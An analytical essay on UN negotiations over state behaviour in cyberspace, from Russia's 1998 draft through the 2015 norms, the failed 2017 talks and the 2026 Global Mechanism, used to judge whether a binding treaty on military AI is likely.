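# What the stalled UN talks on cyber norms suggest about treaties on military AI

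## The UN cyber talks, the 2015 norms and the argument drawn from them

Since 2004 governments have negotiated at the United Nations over how states may use computer networks against one another. In 2015 they agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which describe how states should behave but create no new legal duties. In 2017 they failed to agree on a further report, and they have added little since. In the debate about military AI, some governments want a treaty that would legally bind the states that join it. It would cover autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The argument from the cyber talks is that such a treaty is unlikely soon, at least one that includes the major military powers, because whatever kept the cyber talks from going beyond voluntary norms is also present in military AI.

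### How a group of governmental experts works

The UN did most of its early cyber work through Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, asks the Secretary-General to study a subject with the help of experts from a limited number of states. The Secretary-General appoints the experts and tries to spread the seats across regions. Six such groups on information security, the cyber GGEs, met between 2004 and 2021. A separate group, the weapons GGE, discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through added protocols.

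The members are formally independent experts who advise the Secretary-General. James Lewis wrote in CSIS's *Sustaining Progress in International Negotiations on Cybersecurity* (2017) that in practice they represent their countries and mostly come from foreign ministries. Lewis, who served as a consultant to three of the cyber GGEs, called the format an increasingly unsatisfactory proxy for negotiation between states. A GGE's report cannot exceed 7,000 words, including the list of experts' names and titles.

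The groups' meetings are closed and leave no records, so outsiders see only the mandate at the start and the report at the end. According to the conference record *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security* (Mueller, 2017), Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute advised people to read the reports as negotiated outcomes, in which the omissions are often more informative than the text. The early groups had 15 members and the 2016–17 group had 25, but by then fewer than a quarter of the UN's 193 member states had ever taken part.

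Under the consensus rule, a GGE adopts a text only if no participating state objects, so each state has a veto. States can also use that veto to bargain. RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026), a commentary from a London defence institute, recounts that the 2010 group put capacity building (help for poorer states in securing their networks) into its report because the South African expert insisted on it. Every later cyber GGE that reached agreement gave the topic a full section.

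If the experts agree, the Secretary-General sends their report to the General Assembly, which may welcome it or ask states to follow it. If they don't, the Assembly gets a short procedural note. Neither outcome creates law, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters (Maurer, 2011). From 2019 to 2025, the main cyber forum was a succession of two open-ended working groups (OEWGs), UN negotiating groups that every member state could join. Louise Marie Hurel's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* (RUSI, 2025) contrasted this universal membership with the more exclusive GGEs. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, succeeded the second OEWG and first met in 2026. Like the OEWGs, it is open to every member state and works by consensus.

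### What a voluntary norm does and a treaty does differently

A state that breaks a treaty it has joined has broken the law. The other parties can demand that it stop and make good the damage, and some treaties let them take it to a court. If a state ignores a voluntary norm, others can say publicly that it has fallen short of their expectations, but the norm by itself entitles them to nothing more. The same act may also breach an existing legal duty, but the victim's legal claim then comes from that duty and would exist without the norm.

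The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which set out the eleven norms, states that norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. According to the report, they can set a standard by which governments judge each other's conduct and intentions.

None of this rules out a treaty later. Maurer cited legal scholars who had observed that non-binding texts often become binding obligations as awareness grows. Some of the people who steered the cyber talks towards norms had this in mind.

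### From Russia's 1998 draft to the 2013 report

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the Secretary-General about "information weapons", whose destructive effect he thought might compare with that of weapons of mass destruction. Russia's UN ambassador, Lavrov (1998), forwarded the letter with a draft resolution in *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*. The draft invited states to give their views on several questions, including whether to develop "international legal regimes" that would prohibit particularly dangerous information weapons. Later accounts, including those of Lewis and RUSI, usually call the draft a proposal for a treaty, which fairly describes Russia's aim but not the text it tabled.

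Even that wording was soon dropped. When Russia introduced the text in committee in late October, a United Nations (1998) press release summarised the issue as legal regimes to secure networks and combat crime, with no mention of banning weapons. Maurer found that the version the General Assembly adopted without a vote that winter requested views on "international principles".

Each side distrusted the other's motives. Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience* traced the Russian initiative to wariness of American doctrines for information warfare. American and European officials suspected that a treaty on "information security" would give governments cover to censor. Russian defence experts pointed out at the time that the United States led in the technology and so had little incentive to limit its use. Americans also argued that nobody could verify a ban on offensive tools. Richard Clarke,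 a White House security official in those years, later wrote that the United States had blocked cyber arms control almost single-handedly, and admitted that he had "rejected the Russian proposal".

The first cyber GGE met in 2004 and 2005, with experts from 15 states and a Russian chairman, Andrey Krutskikh. The United Nations note on its work records only that the members reached no consensus "given the complexity of the issues involved". RUSI blames American opposition. A.A. Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation quoted by Maurer, said instead that the members could not agree whether existing law, including international humanitarian law (IHL), was sufficient to regulate hostile uses of cyber technologies. IHL governs conduct in armed conflict and includes a duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The two explanations may well describe the same dispute, since the American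 position came to be that the laws on physical weapons should apply in cyberspace too, while Russia wanted new law.

In October 2005 the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution, and it kept voting no through 2008, while China and other states became co-sponsors. The Obama administration began actively promoting norms after a decade in which Washington had largely ignored the subject at the UN (Maurer and Healey, 2016). In 2010 the United States co-sponsored the Russian resolution for the first time. By then Russia had dropped the request for definitions, which could have been a first step towards arms control, and the resolution referred to "concepts" instead of "principles".

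The second cyber GGE, again under Krutskikh, reached agreement the same year. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) ends with five recommendations, which total 94 words by Lewis's count. The main one is that states should keep talking about norms. Lewis explains that a treaty was "politically impossible" because the major states distrusted each other. Non-binding norms and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information to reduce the risk of misjudgement, looked achievable and might in time create conditions for a formal agreement. The models were Cold War military arrangements in Europe and the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier states voluntarily limit missile exports.

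The next group went much further. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), experts from 15 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable" to the digital environment. According to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026), this was the first time a cyber GGE had said so explicitly. The experts added that state sovereignty applies to network infrastructure on a state's territory. They left the question of how the law applies for further study. Their report gives one paragraph to a draft code of conduct from Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and only notes that it exists.

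### The eleven norms of 2015

The fourth cyber GGE had 20 members and finished in June 2015. Its eleven norms fall roughly into four groups.

| Purpose | What states should do or not do |
| --- | --- |
| Restraint | Not knowingly let their territory serve for internationally wrongful acts; not damage critical infrastructure; not harm other states' computer emergency response teams or use their own for attacks |
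| Security at home | Protect their own critical infrastructure; safeguard the supply chain and curb the spread of malicious tools; encourage people to report software vulnerabilities |
| Mutual help | Cooperate on stability; exchange information and prosecute criminal and terrorist uses; answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| Judgement and rights | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to attribute; respect human rights online |

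Most of the eleven norms are sensible steps that few governments would object to. Only the norms on restraint cover things states should not do. All eleven use the word "should", but in a separate section on international law the experts used "must" for several duties they believed already existed, such as the duty not to commit wrongful acts through proxies.

That legal section was harder to negotiate. The experts "noted" the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable", without saying that these come from IHL. According to RUSI, Russia and China had refused to have the principles named among the norms and accepted them only here, with their origin left out. Vignard took "noted" as a sign of disagreement, arguing that a united group would have written that the principles of IHL apply. The experts also avoided the word "self-defence", referring instead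 to an "inherent right of States to take measures". In 2017 the next group tried to spell these matters out and failed to agree.

In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the report. Mueller records that the call was unanimous, so the norms have had the political backing of the whole UN membership, but their legal status has not changed. Grigsby, in *The 2015 GGE Report*, noted that *Politico* had called the agreement a breakthrough because it enshrined norms the United States had been promoting, but that much of the text recycled language from earlier reports.

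### One norm up close: critical infrastructure

The norm against attacking systems that provide public services, such as electricity or water, gets the most attention. According to the 2015 UN report, a state should not carry out or knowingly support any operation "contrary to its obligations under international law that intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use.

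The first half of that quotation limits the norm to acts that international law already forbids. Suppose a state's military breaks into the control systems of a neighbour's electricity grid and cuts off a city for one night. In peacetime the neighbour would certainly argue that this was illegal, citing its sovereignty, the rule against intervention in its internal affairs and perhaps the Charter's ban on the use of force. The attacker could answer that a short blackout with no physical damage is not a use of force, or claim that it was defending itself. It could also argue that sovereignty is a background principle and not a rule that a state can violate. *Back to Square One*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, mentions that the US Defense Department had raised doubts along these lines by 2017.

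The attacker's case may be stronger in wartime. IHL lets a belligerent strike a military objective if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A power station that feeds an air base may be a military objective, and if the strike on it is lawful, the norm does not apply.

The norm also has smaller gaps. The experts did not define critical infrastructure, but suggested that each state might volunteer its own view of which categories count. The norm covers damage and impairment, so an intruder who plants malicious code in a grid and leaves it dormant has arguably not yet breached it. RUSI suggests a new norm against planting such code in peacetime.

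The qualifier is easy to overlook because the experts left it out of the summary at the front of their report, but they hardly included it in the norm by accident. Without it, states following the norm would have had to give up some operations that the law of war permits, and the group had said a few paragraphs earlier that its norms would not ask for that.

### The argument in numbered steps

With this background, the argument about military AI runs as follows.

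1. The cyber talks produced only voluntary norms and then stalled.
2. They stalled because of the consensus rule, the major powers' wish to keep their freedom of action, the difficulty of verifying conduct, and disputes over what existing law requires.
3. Military AI shares these features.
4. So a binding treaty on military AI that includes the major powers is unlikely soon.

The first two steps of the argument concern only cyber, and RUSI makes most of the same points without drawing the conclusion about AI. It calls the 2015 agreement the high point of the negotiations. It also says that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, and that third-party inspection would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. RUSI gives even more weight to another cause of the stalled talks, which is that cyber attacks have never frightened governments into serious negotiations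 as the Cuban Missile Crisis did.

Step 2 is a causal claim, so it needs evidence that the four obstacles made the talks go badly, not just that they were present at the time. Step 3 is a broad comparison. "AI in the military domain", the UN's term, includes intelligence analysis and planning as well as weapons, and the four obstacles may not affect all of these equally.

The conclusion does not rule out a treaty among willing states without the major powers, or a political declaration that all the major powers sign.

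## Why the 2017 talks failed and how far they recovered

Governments expected a lot from the fifth cyber GGE. In *Parabasis*, Tikk and Kerttunen (2018) count at least 60 governments competing for the 20 seats not reserved for the permanent members of the Security Council. Both writers had worked inside the process, Tikk as an adviser to the Estonian expert in three successive groups and Kerttunen as an adviser to the Finnish expert in the fifth.

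The General Assembly had asked the group to study how international law applies to states' use of computer networks. The 2015 group had answered the same question with little more than a list of principles. In June 2017 the 25 experts, chaired by Germany's Karsten Geier, failed to agree on paragraph 34 of their draft report. Because the group could adopt a report only by consensus, it also lost the rest of the draft, including the parts on norms and confidence-building measures, where the experts had made progress.

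### The dispute over paragraph 34

The paragraph dealt with self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law. In *Explanation of Position* (2017), the American expert, Michele Markoff, said she had sought "clear and direct statements" on how all three apply in cyberspace. Cuba also published a statement, which two international lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, quoted and attacked a week later in Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017).

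Outsiders know less about the other objectors. Delerue notes in *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2018) that Russia's foreign ministry published a statement on 29 June. He reads Cuba and Russia as both rejecting the application of self-defence, countermeasures and IHL to cyberspace, while reaffirming that international law in general applies there. China had published nothing when he wrote, so accounts of its position in the group rely on reports and inference, as do most accounts of Russia's motives.

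Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force to defend itself against an armed attack. Markoff wanted the report to confirm that this right covers attacks through computer networks. Cuba replied that the draft was meant to equate malicious use of these technologies with an armed attack. If it did, a government could respond to a damaging hack with missiles and claim UN approval.

Schmitt and Vihul thought this far-fetched. They wrote that very few cyber operations would ever amount to an armed attack, and that the International Court of Justice had already found that the right of self-defence applies whatever weapon the attacker uses. They conceded that states had not settled how serious a cyber operation must be to count as an armed attack.

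China reportedly took a stricter line. Tikk and Kerttunen describe a Chinese reading in which the Charter's ban on the use of force is absolute in cyberspace, so any mention of Article 51 would suggest that cyber conflict is acceptable. Russia's position may be less absolute. According to *International Security Today* (2022), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, Moscow thinks the question of self-defence against "information weapons" still needs clarifying. It also wants the General Assembly to update its 1974 list of acts of aggression to cover attacks on information infrastructure.

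A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. The usual cyber example is hacking back. Markoff wanted the report to affirm that the law on countermeasures applies, but the draft apparently referred only to a right to respond to internationally wrongful acts. Cuba objected even to that because it thought the text would endorse "unilateral action". It wanted states to settle such incidents through multilateral bodies.

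The objectors reportedly also raised the difficulty of working out who carried out an attack. A state with a large intelligence service can identify its attacker more often than Cuba can, so it would get more use out of a right to retaliate. Schmitt and Vihul accepted that this might explain Cuba's politics but considered it irrelevant to whether the right exists. They added that the law already discourages carelessness, because a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law, even if its mistake was reasonable.

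Markoff wanted the report to name international humanitarian law (IHL), because the 2015 experts had listed its principles without saying where they came from. Cuba said that this would "legitimize a scenario of war and military actions" in cyberspace. Schmitt and Vihul answered that Cuba had confused two questions, whether a state may go to war and how it must fight once a war has begun. IHL deals only with how states fight, and it binds both sides regardless of who started the war. Schmitt and Vihul also pointed out that China, Russia and Cuba had all joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges them to review the legality of new weapons.

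### Had the objectors politicised settled law?

Schmitt and Vihul concluded that only the deliberate politicisation of well-accepted law could explain the failure. They make a good case on self-defence and international humanitarian law, since it is hard to see why either should stop applying when the weapon is a computer program.

Schmitt and Vihul's case on countermeasures is weaker. They call that issue "more nuanced" because states can agree on special rules for one field that displace the general ones, as they have done in world trade. They say none of the objectors argued for such an exception. But Tikk and Kerttunen report that some governments were unwilling to discuss countermeasures at all, and that others worried about states that did not accept the customary limits on them. Schmitt and Vihul were also not neutral, since they had edited the second *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement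 of cyber law by independent experts. According to Delerue, the manual drew criticism for relying mostly on experts from NATO countries.

Even where they have the law right, they don't quite answer Cuba's complaint, which was about the effect a UN text would have. A government can accept that IHL does not authorise war and still fear that a UN report setting out the lawful ways to fight in cyberspace would make fighting there look normal. Tikk and Kerttunen think it legally impossible to read Article 51 as an invitation to cyber conflict, but they grant that this legal view leaves out the political wish that cyber war never become a reality. They add that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, which argued most strongly for the Western reading, had operational interests in cyberspace.

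Much of the disagreement arose because international law permits self-defence and countermeasures but also limits them. Markoff emphasised the limits, arguing that a report that left out lawful responses would fail to make clear that the law constrains states. Cuba saw mainly the permissions, and had less to gain from them because it had fewer means of using them.

### Two groups in place of one

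In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups on the same subject. Russia sponsored the first OEWG, which was approved by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States backed a sixth GGE, which was approved by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 governments must have voted for both.

Both groups reached consensus in 2021, although as rivals they could easily have produced incompatible sets of rules. The OEWG finished first and reaffirmed that international law applies to states' use of these technologies. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, call its report less detailed than the GGE's, but say it carried particular weight because every UN member had been able to take part. The chairman put other points from the discussion, including legal questions that states had not resolved, into a separate summary that did not commit any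 state to them.

The GGE went further on substance, elaborating on sovereignty, non-intervention, the peaceful settlement of disputes and the ban on the use of force. It was also the first cyber GGE to name international humanitarian law, which it noted applies only in armed conflict. The experts recalled the four principles from 2015 and said that how and when these apply needed further study. They added that recalling the principles did not legitimise or encourage conflict.

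That last assurance almost directly answers Cuba's 2017 objection, which suggests that part of the dispute was about wording and open to compromise. It is unclear why Russia and China would have accepted the sentence if the objectors had only wanted to keep the laws of war out of cyberspace. The Russian Foreign Ministry welcomed the report as proof that states can agree when experts work "without politicisation". Four years earlier, Schmitt and Vihul had criticised Russia's side for politicisation.

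The experts made less progress on the other two disputes. They returned to the 2015 wording, which avoids the term "self-defence". Gronke and Steinbrecher do not list countermeasures among the additions.

### From the second OEWG to the Global Mechanism

On Russia's initiative, the General Assembly created a second OEWG, which met from 2021 to 2025. *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counted 77 states speaking in the first of the group's 11 sessions, 92 in the ninth and 88 in the last. African states accounted for much of the increase. The group's most concrete result was a global directory of contact points that governments can use to reach each other during an incident.

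The old disagreements came back in this group. In 2024, 13 states submitted a paper on how IHL applies to cyber operations in armed conflict, while China and Russia stressed that states had reached no consensus on this. Russia and five co-sponsors also proposed a concept for a UN convention on information security, which China, Cuba and Iran supported. Many other states thought it premature to discuss new legal rules before working out how the existing ones apply, though Brazil and the Philippines saw no contradiction between the two tasks. In its 2023 progress report, the OEWG noted that states might develop additional binding obligations in future, if appropriate. This wording allowed Russia to keep pressing for a convention without committing any state to negotiate one.

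The group adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. The digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), called the consensus a major achievement that had been far from certain, but worried about what states had given up to reach it. The recommendations were modest. According to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*, they call for continued discussion in every area.

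The OEWG did settle where that discussion would take place. The General Assembly endorsed its plan for the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July 2026 under Egriselda López of El Salvador. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that states adopted the agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries without objection. They disagreed about who should appoint the people running the two thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on capacity building. States had already argued over this at an organisational session in March, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

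Russia pressed again for legally binding agreements at the July plenary, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports. States also argued over which outside organisations could attend. A single government can block an applicant without giving a reason, and governments blocked 50 of the 92 applicants, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The thematic groups are scheduled to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

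### What "stalled" means

The argument about military AI starts from the claim that the cyber talks stalled, and whether that is true depends on what "stalled" means. The talks paused for about two years after the 2017 failure, but the UN has had at least one forum on the subject every year since 2019, so the claim is wrong if it means that states stopped meeting. The Global Mechanism has no end date. It works in five-year cycles, and the conference that closes each cycle can change how it operates but cannot end it.

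Calling the talks "stalled" is close to right if it means they have produced no new rules. The Global Mechanism inherited the eleven norms that the experts wrote in 2015. Most of what states have added since then explains or supports those commitments, as with the GGE's sentence on IHL and the directory of contact points. EU Cyber Direct expects more of this in the first cycle and advises observers to judge the Mechanism by implementation rather than treaty-making. It also sees a risk in the Mechanism being permanent, because the OEWG's deadlines pushed states to agree on texts.

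Some of the movement since 2017 has happened outside the negotiations. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that 37 states had published positions by October 2026 on how international law applies in cyberspace. That is fewer than one in five UN members, but these positions can matter legally because customary law develops from what states do and what they accept as law.

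Published positions can also put disagreements on record. In 2018 Britain took the view that sovereignty is only a principle, not a rule that a cyber operation can break. Russia and China understand sovereignty very differently. The 37 published positions therefore do not all endorse the same reading of the law.

The UN talks have stalled in the sense that they have produced no binding rules on what states may do to one another through computer networks. The UN did adopt a binding convention on cybercrime in these years, but that treaty is about pursuing criminals. This is the relevant sense of "stalled" for predicting whether there will be binding treaties on military AI, so the first step of the argument holds if the word is used this narrowly.

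### How well the proposed causes hold up

The second step in the argument is that the 2017 talks failed because of the consensus rule, disputes over existing law, the major powers' wish to keep their freedom of action, and the difficulty of verifying conduct. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

The best-supported explanation for the failure of the 2017 talks is disagreement over how existing international law applies. Markoff gave this as her reason for rejecting the 2017 draft, and Gronke and Steinbrecher cite a UN record that lists it among the reasons for the failure. It is less clear that this disagreement was the root cause. Tikk and Kerttunen doubt that the talks had a single decisive point of failure, and think the legal disagreement came largely from underlying political differences.

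One such difference was the long-standing one between Western governments, which relied on existing law, and Russia and China, which wanted new law. A UN report explaining how existing law covers cyber attacks would have helped the Western side, so the objectors had a reason to resist in cyberspace even rules they accept elsewhere. This is an inference about motive, but it fits what came later. Dominioni and Persi Paoli blame three factors for the limited results of the 2021–25 OEWG, the first being the dispute over whether to develop new commitments or implement existing ones.

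The consensus rule let a few objectors block the 2017 group's report, but it does not explain why they objected. States reached agreement under the same rule in 2010, 2013 and 2015, twice in 2021, and in 2025. It is not obvious that voting would have produced more. When the General Assembly voted in 2018, it created two forums but no new rules. Delerue considered majority voting for the GGE and expected heavy criticism of any small group that adopted texts over its members' objections. The consensus rule probably does more to weaken agreements than to prevent them, because the least willing government has to accept every sentence.

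All sides plausibly wanted freedom of action, though the evidence is circumstantial. Markoff accused the objectors of believing they could act in cyberspace with no limits. Schmitt and Vihul suggested, as one possibility among several, that the objectors wanted to deny the West a legal justification for responding to attacks. Tikk and Kerttunen suspect Western states of also wanting freedom of action, since a firm rule of sovereignty could hinder their cyber espionage and low-intensity operations. Each side thus wanted the rules that would hinder the other more, which makes a bargain difficult even if nobody is acting in bad faith. However, some of the caution in the 2021–25 OEWG had little to do with freedom to act abroad. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found states wary of confidence-building and capacity-building proposals that might intrude on matters within their own jurisdiction.

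Verification is the least supported explanation for the failure in 2017. The difficulty of attribution, or identifying an attacker, did come up, but as an objection to countermeasures. Verifying a treaty would instead mean checking whether a state secretly keeps or uses tools it has promised to give up. American officials had raised the difficulty of verification against Russia's early proposals, and it may well have discouraged them from negotiating. No UN group got far enough with a treaty text to find out whether verification would prevent agreement.

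Two causes outside the list also deserve some weight. One is bad relations between the major powers, which Schmitt and Vihul mentioned in 2017. The second OEWG's *Draft Final Report* (2025) also called the geopolitical environment very challenging. Yet that OEWG reached consensus during the war in Ukraine, so bad relations may limit what states agree on without preventing agreement. The other cause is a lack of urgency, which RUSI stressed and Tikk and Kerttunen also saw in the 2017 outcome. Tikk and Kerttunen argue that the GGEs never had a real prospect of dealing with hard security questions, and that the failure was therefore less alarming than it looked.

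A broader objection to treating the cyber record as a failed attempt at a treaty is that states never formally negotiated one on cyber war. In its 1998 draft, Russia only asked for views, and the GGEs could study the law but not make it. In the second OEWG, states discussed the Russian concept for a convention but opened no negotiations on it.

The objection is factually correct, and it limits what we can conclude from the second step. The four obstacles may explain why states did not begin negotiating a treaty, but the record cannot show that any of them would have defeated one under negotiation. The record is still not encouraging. Russia has failed for more than 25 years to persuade the United States and its allies to start negotiations, and unwillingness to negotiate can last as long as any disagreement over terms. It can also end faster, because it depends on the policy of particular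 governments. The United States, for example, reversed its position on Russia's resolution between 2005 and 2010.

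## Whether voluntary norms changed conduct, and how a binding cybercrime treaty passed

The public record of attacks on infrastructure shows little sign that the eleven norms of 2015 restrained states. If they had, the lack of a treaty would matter less.

### Three operations against infrastructure

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms, attackers switched off the power in parts of Ukraine. They used legitimate credentials to operate circuit breakers remotely, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems. More than 225,000 customers lost power, most of them for a few hours. US prosecutors charged no one for the attack until October 2020, when a grand jury indicted six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, according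 to the US Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

The attack breached the norm against damaging critical infrastructure only if it also violated international law. Russia could have called the blackout a wartime strike on a military objective, since fighting in eastern Ukraine had begun in 2014. But the power companies served the west of the country and the area around Kyiv, far from the front, and the military advantage is hard to see, so the attack was probably a breach. Russia denied involvement and so never had to offer a legal defence.

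NotPetya, the second operation in the indictment, did far more damage. The malware spread through a Ukrainian accounting program on 27 June 2017, days after the fifth cyber GGE failed. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. Three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion, according to the Justice Department, and CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. The United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military in February 2018.

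NotPetya is relevant to two norms, the one on infrastructure and the one on supply chains and malicious tools. It is the clearest breach of the three cases, because the malware spread without regard to whose computers it destroyed, and the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. But the infrastructure norm covers only intentional damage, and Russia may not have intended the damage outside Ukraine. The legal basis for complaint was also not fully settled. Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty, then three months later took the view that sovereignty is only a principle, not a binding rule.

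In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments exposed a hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 American agencies said the group worked for the Chinese state and had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies this.

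Nobody has reported an outage caused by Volt Typhoon, so it does not clearly break the norm against damaging or impairing critical infrastructure. The European think tank interface uses that norm as an example of wording that can be too ambiguous for operational purposes. Haataja (2022) argues in *Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure under Norms of Responsible State Behaviour* that the norm makes existing law harder to apply. The United States also has reasons to like the ambiguity. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American forces had placed code inside Russia's electricity grid.

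*Disconnects in state cyber behaviour*, by ICT4Peace, a foundation that campaigns for peaceful uses of technology, describes the infrastructure norm as the most important of the eleven. The foundation had expected states to respect the norm because the UN endorsed it, and was disappointed. Russia and China deny operations against infrastructure instead of defending them, but this is weak evidence that they respect the norm, because governments denied their covert operations long before 2015.

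### The US–China agreement on commercial espionage

The best evidence that a voluntary commitment can change conduct comes from outside the UN. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. It also followed a threat. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that press leaks in the preceding weeks had suggested Washington was considering sanctions on Chinese people or entities that profited from cyber theft.

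The main measurement of what followed is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese state interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of which affected American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the monthly figure at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

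FireEye did not credit the agreement with most of this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. It pointed to Xi's military reforms, which brought hacking under central control, and to an anti-corruption campaign that discouraged officials from using state resources for private ends. It also cited public exposure of Chinese operations from 2013 and pressure from the United States, which indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. FedScoop, however, reported that the agreement noticeably accelerated the decline.

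The fall may also be partly an illusion. FireEye saw mainly what happened to its customers, and a sceptic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor thought the sample too small to establish a trend. In such data, hackers who have become harder to detect look the same as hackers who have stopped. FireEye described one group that replaced its tools after a public report exposed them, adding features to avoid detection. Another apparently gave up on American targets but kept breaking into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Still, FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a decline in hacking.

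Thirteen of the groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Whether this broke the pledge depended on why the data was stolen, which outsiders can rarely tell. FireEye gave the example of navigation technology, which is useful to both an air force and a manufacturer. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly limited evidence that China had blatantly violated the terms, and noted that their ambiguity made violations hard to show. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology companies, and a senior official said the conduct violated the 2015 commitment.

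Most plausibly, American pressure produced both the pledge and part of the fall, and the pledge let Beijing do what it already had reasons to do without losing face. If so, the effect depended on the pressure continuing. The Diplomat (2018) warned that China could end the "lull" if it felt cheated.

### The missing baseline

To show that a norm worked, we would need to know how many attacks there would have been without it. Suppose researchers count 40 state attacks on infrastructure in the five years before 2015 and 60 in the five years after. The norm may have failed, investigators may have become better at finding attacks, or states may have gained more hackers and would have launched 100 attacks without the norm. A fall from 60 to 40 would be just as ambiguous.

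The counts also depend on the method. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) recorded 73 operations in May 2024, against a long-run average of 69 a month. But *Cyber Conflict Briefing May 2024* (Bund, Zettl-Schabath and Müller, 2024) attributes the higher numbers since early 2023 partly to wider criteria for inclusion. EuRepoC began systematically recording operations against critical infrastructure in March 2023, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading for the attacks that the norm covers.

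There does not appear to be a systematic study of compliance with the eleven norms. Such a study would be difficult even with perfect data on incidents. The infrastructure norm applies only to unlawful acts, so researchers would have to decide whether each attack was unlawful before they could count it as a breach, and states disagree about the law.

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found in 2014 that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, mostly at low severity. States were already holding back before the norms existed, which makes it harder to credit the norms with any restraint since 2015. They may have feared retaliation or found cyber attacks less useful than expected.

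The three infrastructure cases therefore show that the norms did not reliably stop two major powers. The norms may still have prevented other attacks, but these cases can't settle that, because an attack that a government decided against leaves no trace.

### How the cybercrime convention got through

The UN's binding convention on cybercrime, like the talks on state conduct, began with Russia. The digital-rights group EFF traces it to a draft Russia proposed in October 2017. Western governments saw no need for a new treaty because they already had the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that Russia had never joined.

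In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiating a cybercrime treaty. The United States, EU members and other democracies voted no, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the treaty. The Assembly set up an ad hoc committee open to all member states. According to The Record's *On eve of final negotiations, US says consensus growing*, the United States decided to take part once it saw that other countries wanted a treaty, and then worked to keep the text narrow.

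In May 2021 the Assembly gave the committee a voting rule that the cyber GGEs and OEWGs never had. The committee had to seek consensus first, but if that failed it could decide matters of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting. No single government could therefore block the treaty. The opponents of 2019 could still block it if they stayed together, because Russia and its supporters had won that year's vote by 79 to 60, which is only about 57 per cent.

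The negotiators still nearly ran out of time. They disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover only attacks on computers and data or also other crimes committed using a computer, which could include things people write. Lawfare reports that a negotiating text from November 2022 listed nearly 30 crimes and the May 2023 draft about a dozen. *Endgame* (2024), by the organised-crime research network GI-TOC, found no consensus on any key issue ahead of what was meant to be the final session in early 2024. That session ended without a treaty, and the committee met again in late July.

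On 8 August 2024 Iran demanded votes on deleting several human rights provisions and lost them all. Its attempt to remove a paragraph saying that the treaty does not permit the suppression of human rights failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The committee then adopted the whole text by consensus (Deen, 2024, *US Supports UN Cybercrime Treaty but With Reservations*). Under a pure consensus rule, Iran could have held up the entire treaty over that paragraph, but after losing the votes it let the text through. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

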